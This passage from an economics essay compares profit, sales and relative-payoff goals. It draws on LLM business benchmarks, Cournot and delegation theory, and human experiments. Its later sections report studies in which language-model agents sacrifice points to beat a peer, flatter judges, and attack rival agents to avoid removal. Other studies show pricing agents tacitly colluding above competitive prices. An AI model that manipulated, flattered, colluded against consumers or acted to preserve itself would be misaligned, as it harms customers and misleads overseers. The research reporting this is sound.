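A team that tops a practice ranking against scripted firms could therefore badly misjudge its chances in the real contest. The experiment does not show why the order changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may be better at optimising against stable opponents and Gemini at responding to active ones, and they propose testing price-following, capacity, stock and market share as mechanisms. They used only one group of six models for Arena, so a different group might have produced yet another leader.

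Zhang and colleagues don't report each model's sales or market share in ERPBench, so we also can't tell whether the most valuable firm sold the most. A low valuation may not reflect a firm's strategy at all, because the simulator skips any production order that the factory lacks the machine time or materials for. This happened 3,761 times in 1,200 plays. A model with a sensible strategy would still have had less to sell than planned if it ordered more than its factory could make.

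### Selling nothing and coming first

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) uses real customers instead of simulated ones. Three language models each ran five small online businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and email, and had to deliver its product within 24 hours of an order. The task was to make a profit, and Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit per business. The 15 businesses sold different things, from funeral programmes to messages from Santa, so unlike the firms in CEO Arena, they did not all compete for the same customers.

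| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The individual results published by Andon Labs show that the winner, Astra, made no sales, and its five businesses lost between $18 and $254 each. Claude's funeral-programme business brought in $338, the most of Claude's five, and lost $503, the most of all 15. But fewer sales did not reliably mean a better result, since Gemini made a single sale and came last.

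Astra won largely by spending little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was still correct, because a business that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15.

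This may reveal little about the value of pursuing sales. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, whereas a business run by people typically manages about 4 percent. At 4 percent, with the same average order, Claude would have taken in roughly $940 more across its five businesses. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, its total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, or $14 per business, putting Claude first and Astra second. The order of the top two depended on how well Claude's advertisements and websites worked over little more than three days in the weeks before Christmas.

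Contests also differ in how much a business loses by doing nothing. In MMM-Bench an idle business loses nothing, so caution is hard to beat. In CEO Arena, the passive firm pays overheads every day and keeps reordering stock at its opening targets. It scored between $99,000 and $145,000 less than Rule in every seat where Yan and colleagues tried both. Six of the eight language models scored higher than the passive firm did in the same seat. A cautious strategy like Astra's in MMM-Bench could therefore be a poor choice in CEO Arena.

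A longer contest gives a firm more time to earn back what it spent to win early customers, but also more time to lose them. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts each agent in charge of one subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million, and the agent's result is the company's cash at the end. The only competitors are programmed events that raise what customers expect of the product. The agent can search 19 tables of company data and read simulated social media posts, but it has to infer how satisfied its customers are.

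Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 early on but lost all of its customers partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller base throughout. A scoreboard that counted customers would therefore have shown Opus 4.8 ahead at first and behind later. Losing every customer did not necessarily ruin the result, because the criterion counts only cash. Chen and colleagues observe that Opus 4.8 became more passive after building up a cash reserve. It was one of only three models, along with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose best run ended above the starting $1 million. Under a dividend discount model, a company with no customers would be worth little beyond its cash.

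### When profit is the misleading measure

Like sales, profit can be a misleading measure of who is winning. In the business game Back Bay Battery, a player can lead on profit and still lose because of weak growth. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years and divides a research budget between two technologies. Conventional batteries bring in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and supercapacitors, a newer way of storing energy, bring in the rest. Around the fourth year, foreign price competition cuts into sales of conventional batteries. Supercapacitors can replace them as the source of growth, but only after several years of investment that lowers profit.

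Players can follow revenue, profit and growth for both technologies on their dashboards, but the game doesn't specify which of these students should maximise. For *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) built an interface that passes the game's information to language models, and used it to test 34 models. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, excluding that final-year amount from total revenue to avoid counting it twice. They rescaled each result so that the lowest value in the data became 0 and the highest became 1, then averaged the three. A run with 0.9 on profit, 0.5 on revenue and 0.1 on supercapacitors scores 0.5 and loses to a run with 0.6 on all three.

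Early models such as GPT-3.5 did badly, and later ones improved until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played the game. Models from the second half of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students' average. Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a bias towards the established business. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, earned high total profits but invested too little in supercapacitors to benefit from their growth.

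Whether that counts as bad strategy depends on the criterion. These models would presumably have ranked much higher on total profit, and Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the composite score is sensitive to its weights. They argue that supercapacitor revenue belongs in the score because it indicates the firm's future prospects and would support a higher valuation in the final year. That is reasonable, since a company that relied entirely on conventional batteries is usually weaker by then than when it started, even if it has earned a lot.

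The correlations between the three results also explain why a lead on one guarantees little on another. Among the language models' runs, total profit had a correlation of only 0.20 with final supercapacitor revenue. Among the students it was −0.07, so a student's profit would have been almost no help in predicting how well placed the company was for the future. Total revenue was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.76 for the models and 0.56 for the students. In this game, a ranking by sales would have tracked the composite better than the price example suggests, partly because two of the composite's three components are sales figures.

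In an older experiment at the University of Cambridge, run between February and July 2024, 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o each played the chief executive of a simulated car company. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*, the goal was to survive as long as possible without being dismissed by a virtual board while maximising market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. The car design alone had 250,000 possible combinations of features, and GPT-4o's designs were significantly better than the human players'.

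The researchers compared GPT-4o with two of the best students and two executives. The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o outperformed the best student on both market share and profitability, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research human vs AI CEOs* also reports that AI did better on both measures but struggled with unpredictable disruptions. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, told Business Insider that GPT-4o could not work out how to respond in time when an event like a pandemic changed the market.

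On these accounts, GPT-4o lost its position because it handled shocks badly, and nothing in them suggests that it had sacrificed anything to gain market share. Its lead in share and profit did not measure the ability to handle shocks, which a chief executive needed to stay in office. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so its trouble with shocks may no longer be typical. The dismissal condition is less dated, and Back Bay Battery has a similar one. At the difficulty level Allen and McDonald used for their main results, the game dismisses a player whose sales fall 50 percent short of their own forecast in a single year, however much profit the company has already made.

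## Trying to beat rivals instead of earning more

A firm can get ahead of its rivals by earning more or by making them earn less. In CEO Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol did well on relative payoff partly because its rivals earned less when it was present, though its instructions mentioned only its own score. A firm trying to win by the widest margin may harm a rival even when doing so lowers its own profit.

### Two firms that choose how much to make

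In *Cournot competition*, which takes its name from an economist who studied it in 1838, each firm decides how much to produce and all of them sell at one market price. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 a unit, and the price is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is their total output. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1's profit is (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives its most profitable output, 45 − q₂/2. Firm 2's best output follows the same rule, and both rules hold when each firm makes 30 units. In this Nash equilibrium the price is 40 and each firm earns 900.

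Now suppose firm 1 cares only about its lead, meaning its own profit minus firm 2's. Both firms earn the same margin on every unit, so the lead is

(90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = (90q₁ − q₁²) − (90q₂ − q₂²)

Firm 1 cannot affect the second bracket, and the first is largest at q₁ = 45, so firm 1 makes 45 units whatever firm 2 does.

| Firm 1's units | Firm 2's units | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Firm 1's lead |
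|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 | 225 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When firm 1 raises its output from 30 units to 45, its own profit falls by 225 and its rival's falls by 450. Firm 1 also makes 60 percent of all sales, so a ranking by market share would put it first too. But if firm 2 also tries to maximise its lead, the price falls to cost, both firms earn nothing, and neither is ahead.

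Milder rivalry also reduces profit. If each firm maximises its own profit minus w times its rival's, each makes 90/(3 − w) units. At w = 0.5, each firm makes 36 units and its profit falls from 900 to 648. At w = −1, where each firm values its rival's profit as much as its own, each makes 22.5 units, which maximises their combined profit.

The rule "45 whatever the rival does" depends on having two firms and a straight-line demand curve. With three firms that each try to beat the average of the other two, each firm's best output depends on what the others make. They still settle on 30 units each, for the same total of 90 and a price equal to cost. The example also assumes that firm 2 stays at 30 when firm 1 expands. If firm 2 maximised profit and expected firm 1 to make 45 units, it would cut its own output to 22.5, and firm 1 would earn 1,012.5. This is why committing to a sales target can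 be profitable.

### Survival and imitation

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that maximising profit is not always the best way for a firm to survive. The economist Milton Friedman had suggested that it was, because markets eliminate firms that do anything else. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may lower the chances of its profit-maximising rivals by more. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful". In the example, the firm that makes 45 units is worse off than before but still better placed than its rival.

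The argument applies only to firms with market power, because a wheat farmer who grows an extra tonne hardly moves the price and so hardly hurts anyone. The outcome also depends on how the market removes firms. If the least profitable firm fails, the spiteful firm survives with a profit of 675 and its rival fails with 450. The same happens if each firm must earn 500 to pay its lenders. If each must earn 700, both fail, although both would have survived at the Nash equilibrium.

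Firms can reach the same zero-profit outcome without trying to beat each other. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) studies firms that copy whichever competitor earned the most in the previous period. In the long run, these firms reach the *Walrasian*, or competitive, outcome, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

The two-firm example shows why. Both firms start at 30 units, and firm 1 tries 31. The price drops to 39, so firm 1 earns 899 and firm 2 earns 870. Firm 2 sees that the larger producer did better and copies it, after which each firm earns 868. Had firm 1 tried 29 units instead, it would also have earned 899, but firm 2 would have earned 930, so firm 1 would have gone back to 30. The firms therefore copy increases and reverse decreases until each makes 45 units. Beyond that point the larger producer makes the larger loss, so copying brings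 output back down. The firms overlook that a price drop lowers both their profits, and that the firm that caused it looks successful only because its profit fell less.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) set out the assumptions behind this result in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*. All firms have the same costs and sell the same product. Each can see every firm's output and profit. In any period only some firms can change their output, and occasionally one of them picks an output at random. As these random choices become very rare, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome.

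The proof depends on firms having equal costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that with even the slightest difference in costs, the market will spend some of its time at every outcome where all firms choose the same output. In their experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted the results well. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the theory beyond product markets to games where people share a common resource, such as a fishing ground, and to contests where rivals spend money to win a prize.

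A market-share scoreboard could make matters worse than this theory predicts. While the price is above cost, the firm with the largest share also earns the most profit, so copying the share leader has the same effect as copying the profit leader. Once the price falls below cost, the firm with the largest share loses the most. If both firms make 46 units, each loses 92, yet a firm that moves to 47 still takes first place on share. It would rank second on profit, so a rival that copied the profit leader would not follow it.

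### People who can see their rivals' profits

Huck and colleagues tested imitation on 120 people in four-firm markets over 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Each firm makes 19.8 units in the Nash equilibrium and 24.75 at the competitive outcome. The groups differed in what they knew. Some had full information about demand and costs, along with a calculator for finding the most profitable reply to the others' output. Some saw each rival's output and profit after every period. Others had both kinds of information or neither.

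According to the published version, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999), markets became more competitive when subjects knew their rivals' outputs and profits, and less competitive when they knew more about demand and costs. Some subjects copied successful rivals whenever they could see them, while others moved towards the most profitable reply.

Competition was costly for the players. They took home about 25 German marks on average, compared with 43 if everyone had played the Nash equilibrium throughout. Both sums include a fixed allowance of about 12 marks, so players earned roughly 13 marks from trading instead of 31. Seeing rivals' results doesn't explain the whole gap, because the average covers every group, including one where people saw those results but knew almost nothing about the market and lost money in nearly every period.

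Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) followed up with *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, which compared firms that saw each rival's actions and profits with firms that saw only the average action. The more detailed information again led to more competition. But the effect may wear off. Friedman, Huck and colleagues studied play over many more periods than the usual 50 or so, and found that people were drawn to imitation at first but moved away from it as they learned.

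None of this proves that the players wanted to beat anyone, because copying a successful rival is reasonable when you don't understand the market. To isolate the motive, an experiment needs a choice that can improve a player's lead but not their earnings. Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, describe one that Scodel and colleagues ran in 1959. Two players each choose black or red. If both choose black, they get 3 points each, and if both choose red, they get nothing. If they choose differently, red gets 3 and black gets 1. Red therefore never earns a player more than black would have. Its only advantage is the chance of finishing ahead, but in 20 of 22 pairs, the players both chose red more often than they both chose black. Some of this may have been retaliation, since the pairs played repeatedly.

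Armstrong and Collopy also describe a 1967 experiment by Messick and Thorngate that shows how much visible results can matter. Two players each get 8 points if they both choose black and 5 if they both choose red. If they differ, the player who chose red gets 2 and the other gets 1. The experimenters told players to earn as much as possible and paid them by their points. Among players who saw only their own earnings, about a third chose red. When players also saw what the other player had gained, red made up almost 90 percent of their last 20 choices.

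The 90 percent figure probably overstates how many players cared about winning. Red is also the safer choice for anyone who expects the other player to choose red, and it earns more on average when the chance that the other player will choose black is below 40 percent. A few players who wanted to finish ahead could therefore have led the rest to choose red to protect themselves. Seeing the other player's results would still have triggered the jump.

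In their own experiment, Armstrong and Collopy removed the repetition by giving 1,016 business students and executives, most of them MBA students, a single pricing decision for a fictional company called Big Guys. A high price would earn the company $80 million over five years, and a low price would earn it $40 million. One group saw only these figures. Another also learned that the main competitor would make a profit of $40 million under the high price and a loss of $100 million under the low price. The low price therefore halves Big Guys' profit but widens its lead from $40 million to $140 million. A loss that large might drive the competitor out of business and raise Big Guys' profits after the five years, so Armstrong and Collopy also wrote a version in which the low price hurt the competitor less.

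Armstrong and Green later reviewed the evidence from 1996 and 12 newer studies, and concluded that competitor-oriented objectives are harmful, especially when managers receive information about their competitors' market shares. Telling people to care about profit may not stop them from trying to beat rivals. In a 1994 pricing study that Armstrong and Collopy cite, MBA students seemed to focus on beating their competitors even though the researchers had told them to maximise profit and paid them only for profit.

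Some evidence of this also comes from outside the laboratory. When researchers published the average food prices of individual stores in four American cities, shoppers hardly changed where they bought, but the stores reacted to one another and their prices fell by about 2 percent, which lowered their profits.

### Language models told to compete

Language models can also give up points to get ahead of another model. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to divide points between themselves and a peer. Each model chose one of four options, learned whether it was ahead or behind, and could change its choice. It then saw an option that the peer had supposedly chosen and could change again. The researchers held 896 such conversations for each of three sets of options. One of the sets was:

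| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | +5 |

Option A maximizes a model's own points, and option D maximizes its lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that greatly reduced the peer's points, even when this meant fewer points for itself. Grok 3 Mini mostly prioritized its own points.

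The labels Ramamoorthy and colleagues give these choices are less reliable than the choices themselves. They describe this set as one where a model's points and its lead rise together, but in the options they list, the lead grows as the model's points shrink. They also present a GPT-5 Mini answer as reasoning without envy, although the model rejects option A partly because the peer would gain more. In another set, they call Mistral Small cooperative for reliably choosing B, but suspect Claude and DeepSeek of hiding a competitive motive behind the same choice.

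A model that chooses B gives up one point and turns a deficit into a lead, so the choice shows at most a mild concern with relative payoff. More extreme choices were sometimes poor even as a way of getting ahead. In one conversation, Qwen3-30B responded to an aggressive move by its peer by switching from A to C, which lost it four points. In that set, it could have gained the same lead by choosing B and losing only one point.

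The set-up may have encouraged the models to compare themselves with the peer, because they were told that someone was evaluating them and could see the peer's points from the start. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) compared debates with and without an explicit contest. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same question over several rounds and could read one another's earlier answers. In the competitive version, their instructions described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and said that the losing agent "will be removed from the platform", but also that completing the task came first.

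Ma and colleagues then added a judge that commented on every answer after each round, using criteria such as correctness, clarity and novelty. The prize stayed the same, so only the feedback changed. A separate language model rated the answers for "over-competition", which covers exaggerated claims, inflammatory language, attacks on other agents and flattery. Topic shift is the share of cases where answers drifted measurably over the rounds.

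| Task | Setting | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| Finding facts | Contest | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| Finding facts | Contest with judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| Research proposals | Contest | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| Research proposals | Contest with judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
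| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| Persuasive essays | Contest | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| Persuasive essays | Contest with judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

The contest made the models more combative on every task and made their answers worse. Answers suffered most on tasks where no answer was clearly right, perhaps because a model can't win a factual question by boasting. The judge reduced the combative behaviour on every task and recovered some of the lost factuality in the two open-ended ones, but it halved accuracy on the fact-finding task. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments discouraged the speculative guesses that a difficult search needs. When someone adds such feedback, it is therefore worth checking the results as well as the behaviour.

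When the judge praised certain agents regardless of their answers, several models responded with flattery. Letting the agents vote on the worst answer reduced over-competition overall, but as agents dropped out, the remaining ones increasingly criticised others to save themselves. We can't tell from this experiment how much of this behaviour comes from rivalry itself, because the contest introduced a single winner and a threat of removal at the same time. A debate that removed every agent below a fixed standard would be a useful comparison.

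*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) compares two wordings of the goal given to agents in a Cournot market. Two firms, both run by Google's Gemini, chose how much of each of two products to make over ten rounds. They could see past prices and quantities but not each other's profits. One prompt told each agent to maximise profit "by outperforming your competitor", use aggressive tactics and capture market share. The other asked it to maximise profit "through efficient decision-making".

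The firms split the market within two rounds under the neutral prompt, each dominating one product, but had only partly specialised after five rounds under the competitive prompt. The example from the start of this section shows why splitting the market is more profitable. If two firms compete in two such markets, each earns 900 per market, or 1,800 in total. If each takes one market for itself, it makes 45 units, sells them at 55 and earns 2,025. The competitive wording therefore seems to have delayed a profitable arrangement without preventing it. However, Jain and Kiran report only one ten-round run for each prompt, and the prompts differed in several phrases, so the result is suggestive at best.

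### Language models told to earn

When the instructions mention only profit, language models often don't try to beat their rivals at all. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Both had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and neither prompt mentioned coordination. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could see each other's past prices. They soon settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium, so both earned more than they would have by competing.

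A small change in wording made a large difference here too. One prompt added that agents should not undermine profitability, while the other reminded them that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Across 21 runs of each, the reminder led to lower prices and profits, though both remained above the Nash level. The agents already knew that lower prices usually sell more, since those without the reminder answered correctly when asked about it. Mentioning it seems to have shifted their attention towards undercutting.

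The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound completed runs, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its prices rose by about 5 percent of the markup that a monopolist would charge. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods. The threat of this response deters a firm that cares about profit, but is less of a deterrent to one that cares only about its lead, because a price war that costs both firms the same amount leaves the lead unchanged. Fish and colleagues found that agents built on the newer GPT-5.2 also kept prices high.

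Models show the same restraint when they choose quantities. In Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, language models produced less than the Nash quantity when they faced one another. Prices sometimes reached twice the Nash level, according to the body of the paper (the figure in the abstract is 200 percent above it). Incompetence is unlikely to explain this, because the models chose well against opponents that always played the Nash quantity or the most profitable reply. In larger markets, small firms often produced their Nash quantity or more, while medium-sized and large firms produced less than theirs.

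Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that whether agents keep prices high depends on how companies set them up. Agents that chose a new price every period from a full record of their own and their rivals' past prices could keep prices high against one another. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards the competitive level. This is nearly the reverse of the human experiments, where more detail about rivals led to fiercer competition. But the people in those experiments saw their rivals' profits, so they knew whom to copy, and the two kinds of agent differed in more than the information they had.

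The choice of model also matters. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four low-cost models in charge of four competing firms, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 percent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Gemini captured 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT captured none of it because its prices usually drifted so high that customers left. Some Gemini markets also got stuck at unprofitably high prices. A price above the competitive level therefore doesn't always indicate successful cooperation.

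Lee also mixed the models, and absolute and relative payoffs again diverged. Markets shared by Gemini and Claude captured 92 percent of the possible gain, more than either model managed alone. Gemini started with the highest price and settled highest, which helped keep the whole market profitable. Its partners then priced a few cents below it and took more of the customers. Across the mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, so a ranking by profit would have placed Gemini behind the two models that benefited from its high prices. Gemini could have improved its rank by undercutting them, at the risk of lower profits for everyone.

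## When aiming at sales earns more than aiming at profit

A firm can raise its profit by producing more than seems sensible, if this makes its rival produce less. In the Cournot market of the previous section, firm 1 earns 1,012.5 instead of 900 if it makes 45 units and firm 2, expecting this, cuts its output from 30 to 22.5. Firm 2 then earns 506.25, so firm 1 leads on both market share and profit.

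Firm 1 will struggle to convince firm 2 that it will produce 45 units. Once firm 2 has settled on 22.5 units, firm 1 could earn 1,139 by cutting back to 33.75. Firm 2 can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe an owner who wants profit and merely announces that output.

### Hiring a manager who wants sales

One solution is *strategic delegation*, which means handing a decision to someone with different goals in order to change how others respond. Thomas Schelling described the idea in 1960, and economists applied it to competing firms in the 1980s, among them John Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners care only about profit. They first choose how to pay their managers. The managers then learn each other's contracts and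 decide how much to produce. Each manager maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue

where the owner chooses α. Since profit is revenue minus cost, this is the same as revenue minus α times cost. A manager with an α of 0.5 therefore behaves as if each unit cost 5 instead of 10, and produces more.

Suppose firm 2's manager maximises profit. If firm 1's manager maximises revenue alone (α = 0), firm 1 makes about 36.7 units, firm 2 makes 26.7, and firm 1 earns 978, which is more than it would earn if its manager maximised profit. To reach the ideal 45 units, firm 1's owner must reward sales even more strongly, with a contract equivalent to profit plus a bonus of 22.5 per unit. The owner can offset the bonus by reducing the fixed part of the manager's salary.

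Firm 2's owner can do the same, however. In equilibrium, both contracts are equivalent to profit plus 18 per unit.

| Firm 1's manager maximises | Firm 2's manager maximises | Units | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 30 and 30 | 900 and 900 |
| Profit + 18 per unit | Profit | 42 and 24 | 1,008 and 576 |
| Profit + 18 per unit | Profit + 18 per unit | 36 and 36 | 648 and 648 |

Each owner does better with the bonus whether or not the other uses it, but both would earn more if neither used it. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*. The incentive to reward sales weakens as the number of firms grows. With ten identical firms in this market, the equilibrium bonus would be about 8 per unit.

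### What the rival must know, believe and do

If firm 2 can't see the contract, the contract can't affect its output. Firm 2 will keep making 30 units, and firm 1 will earn only 675 by making 45. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that this makes unobservable contracts useless as commitments. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's incentives eventually, because contracts stay in force for a long time. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) reviews later work that also makes Katz's objection look less severe. In one experiment, for example, experienced players kept the advantage of moving first even when their rivals had a fairly large chance of seeing the wrong move.

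The rival must also believe that the contract will last. If firm 1's owner can secretly rewrite it after firm 2 cuts its output, firm 2 has no reason to cut. According to Ritz, this assumption is still crucial.

An owner could commit more simply by ordering the manager to make a fixed number of units. But if firm 2's owner has ordered exactly 30, firm 1's owner cannot use any contract to get firm 2 to produce less, and firm 1's best output is also 30. Fershtman and Judd therefore rely on uncertainty about demand, which gives owners a reason to want managers who can adjust output, even though a rival can then influence those managers.

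Finally, for a sales goal to earn more, the rival must respond by producing less, and the timing of production can change which firm does so. In *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*, Mujumdar and Pal let firms produce in two periods. If unit costs stay the same or fall moderately over time, there is an equilibrium where a profit-maximising manager leads and a revenue-maximising manager follows. The profit-maximiser's firm may also earn more. In a simulation with several rounds, an agent can therefore move first without a sales goal.

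### Why price competition reverses the advice

When firms choose prices, a firm known to want sales leads its rival to cut its price rather than retreat. In the earlier price-setting market, firms A and B each charge 40 and earn 1,800 in equilibrium. If A commits to a price of 30, B's best reply is to cut its own price to 37.5, and A's earnings fall by 250 to 1,550.

A higher price has the opposite effect, because it leads the rival to charge more too. Fershtman and Judd show that owners in such a market should give profit a weight above 1 and so penalise revenue. In this example the weight is about 1.41, which makes the managers behave as if a unit cost 14.1. Both firms charge 42.7 and earn 1,874. Delegation here helps both owners and hurts their customers, whereas in the Cournot market it lowered the price from 40 to 28. Sklivas reached the same two conclusions.

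But restraint is a poor way to win a contest between the two firms. If only A adopts it, A's best price is about 42.1 and B replies with 40.5. A earns a profit of 1,808, which is 8 more than before, but B earns 1,865 and sells more, so A falls to second place on both share and valuation. The advice to compete less hard is therefore sound for a team that wants to increase its own profit, but a team that needs to finish first has reason to hesitate.

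### Paying managers for market share

An owner can also reward market share. Ritz studies managers who maximise profit plus a fixed reward multiplied by their firm's share. At the equilibrium reward in the Cournot market, a manager values one percentage point of share as much as about 20 in profit. Each firm makes 34.8 units and earns 710, which is less than the 900 it would earn if both managers had profit contracts but more than the 648 it would earn if both contracts rewarded sales. Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn found the same order of profits in *A note on strategic delegation* (2007).

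Market-share contracts cause less fierce competition than one might expect from a measure that directly compares a firm with its rival, because they make a manager cut output less when the rival expands. When a rival makes one more unit, a manager with a profit or sales contract cuts output by 0.5 units, while one with the equilibrium share contract cuts it by only about 0.41. The rival's owner therefore gains less from aggression and rewards it less.

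In this example, if one owner uses a share contract and the other a sales contract, the firm with the share contract takes 56 percent of the market and earns about 779, while its rival earns about 608. Each owner therefore does better by choosing share over sales, whichever the other picks. Ritz proves this for a wide range of demand curves but compares only these types of contract, so some other type might do better still.

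Ritz found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among their criteria for executive pay in their 2004 shareholder documents. Investment banks also compete for places in "league tables", which rank them by share of business instead of profit. General Motors' pay committee tied annual bonuses to net income and market share. In June 2005 the company's discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota.

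Ritz sees carmakers' squeezed profits as an example of the dilemma, in which each firm makes a reasonable choice that hurts them all. The evidence is equally consistent with the firms simply making a mistake. Discounts are price cuts, which the theory advises owners to discourage when firms compete on price. The Cournot model fits better if, as Ritz suggests, we think of carmakers as committing to factory capacity first and setting prices afterwards. Ritz also acknowledges that the examples are selective.

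### What owners and managers do in experiments

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the theory with 72 students who played owners and managers in two-firm markets. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. Owners chose between a contract based on profit and one that added a sales bonus, and everyone saw the choices before the managers set their outputs. The theory predicts that both owners will choose the bonus, but they did so in only 16 to 27 percent of cases across the three versions of the experiment.

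They had good reason to avoid it, because the rival managers did not yield. When only one manager had a bonus, the other should have cut output to 16 units, but on average made between 20.6 and 23. The 2000 working paper by Huck, Müller and Normann gives the owners' average profits in the version where firms met a new rival every round:

| Contracts | Predicted profits | Actual profits |
|---|---|---|
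| Both profit | 400 and 400 | 358 and 358 |
| Sales bonus against profit | 450 and 260 | 343 and 259 |
| Both sales bonus | 290 and 290 | 238 and 238 |

The firm with the sales bonus earned 84 more than its rival but 15 less than it would have if both had kept profit contracts. The other two versions showed the same pattern, with smaller leads and larger losses. A contest organiser who rewarded the more profitable firm would have picked the one with the bonus, although its owner would have been better off without it.

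Huck and colleagues suggest that managers refused to yield because people dislike finishing behind. Software may behave differently. In *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, Du, Ye and Heywood (2013) studied a market with two owners, one private and one public, in which the public owner aimed at overall welfare. Owners chose the predicted weight on sales only when a robot played the manager. One explanation is that owners can see the benefit of the contract more easily when the manager is predictable.

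Another experiment came closer to the theory. In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) had 180 people play a game with no mention of firms or managers. Each principal chose a weight λ between 0 and 2, and the agent then received λ times the principal's own payoff plus (1 − λ) times the rival principal's. A λ of 1 rewards the agent only for its own principal's payoff, while a higher value also rewards it for reducing the rival's.

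In the version that works like Cournot competition, where a player's best reply to aggression is to back off, the theory predicts a λ of 1.4. Principals chose 1.38 on average, though their most common choice was the maximum of 2. They earned an average of 64.5, less than the 73.5 predicted without distorted incentives, so they ended up in the dilemma. In the version that works like price competition, the theory predicts a cooperative λ of 0.6, but principals chose 1.19 on average. Their agents already cooperated more than predicted, so principals had less reason to encourage cooperation. People seem to follow the advice to reward aggression more readily than the advice to reward restraint.

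Field evidence on company pay points the same way, but it is hard to interpret because pay and competition can each affect the other. Potters and Yang describe research in which revenue-based pay became more common as Cournot-like industries grew more concentrated. The pattern appeared only after new rules made companies disclose executives' pay, as we would expect if such contracts work by influencing rivals who can see them.

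### AI agents with known goals

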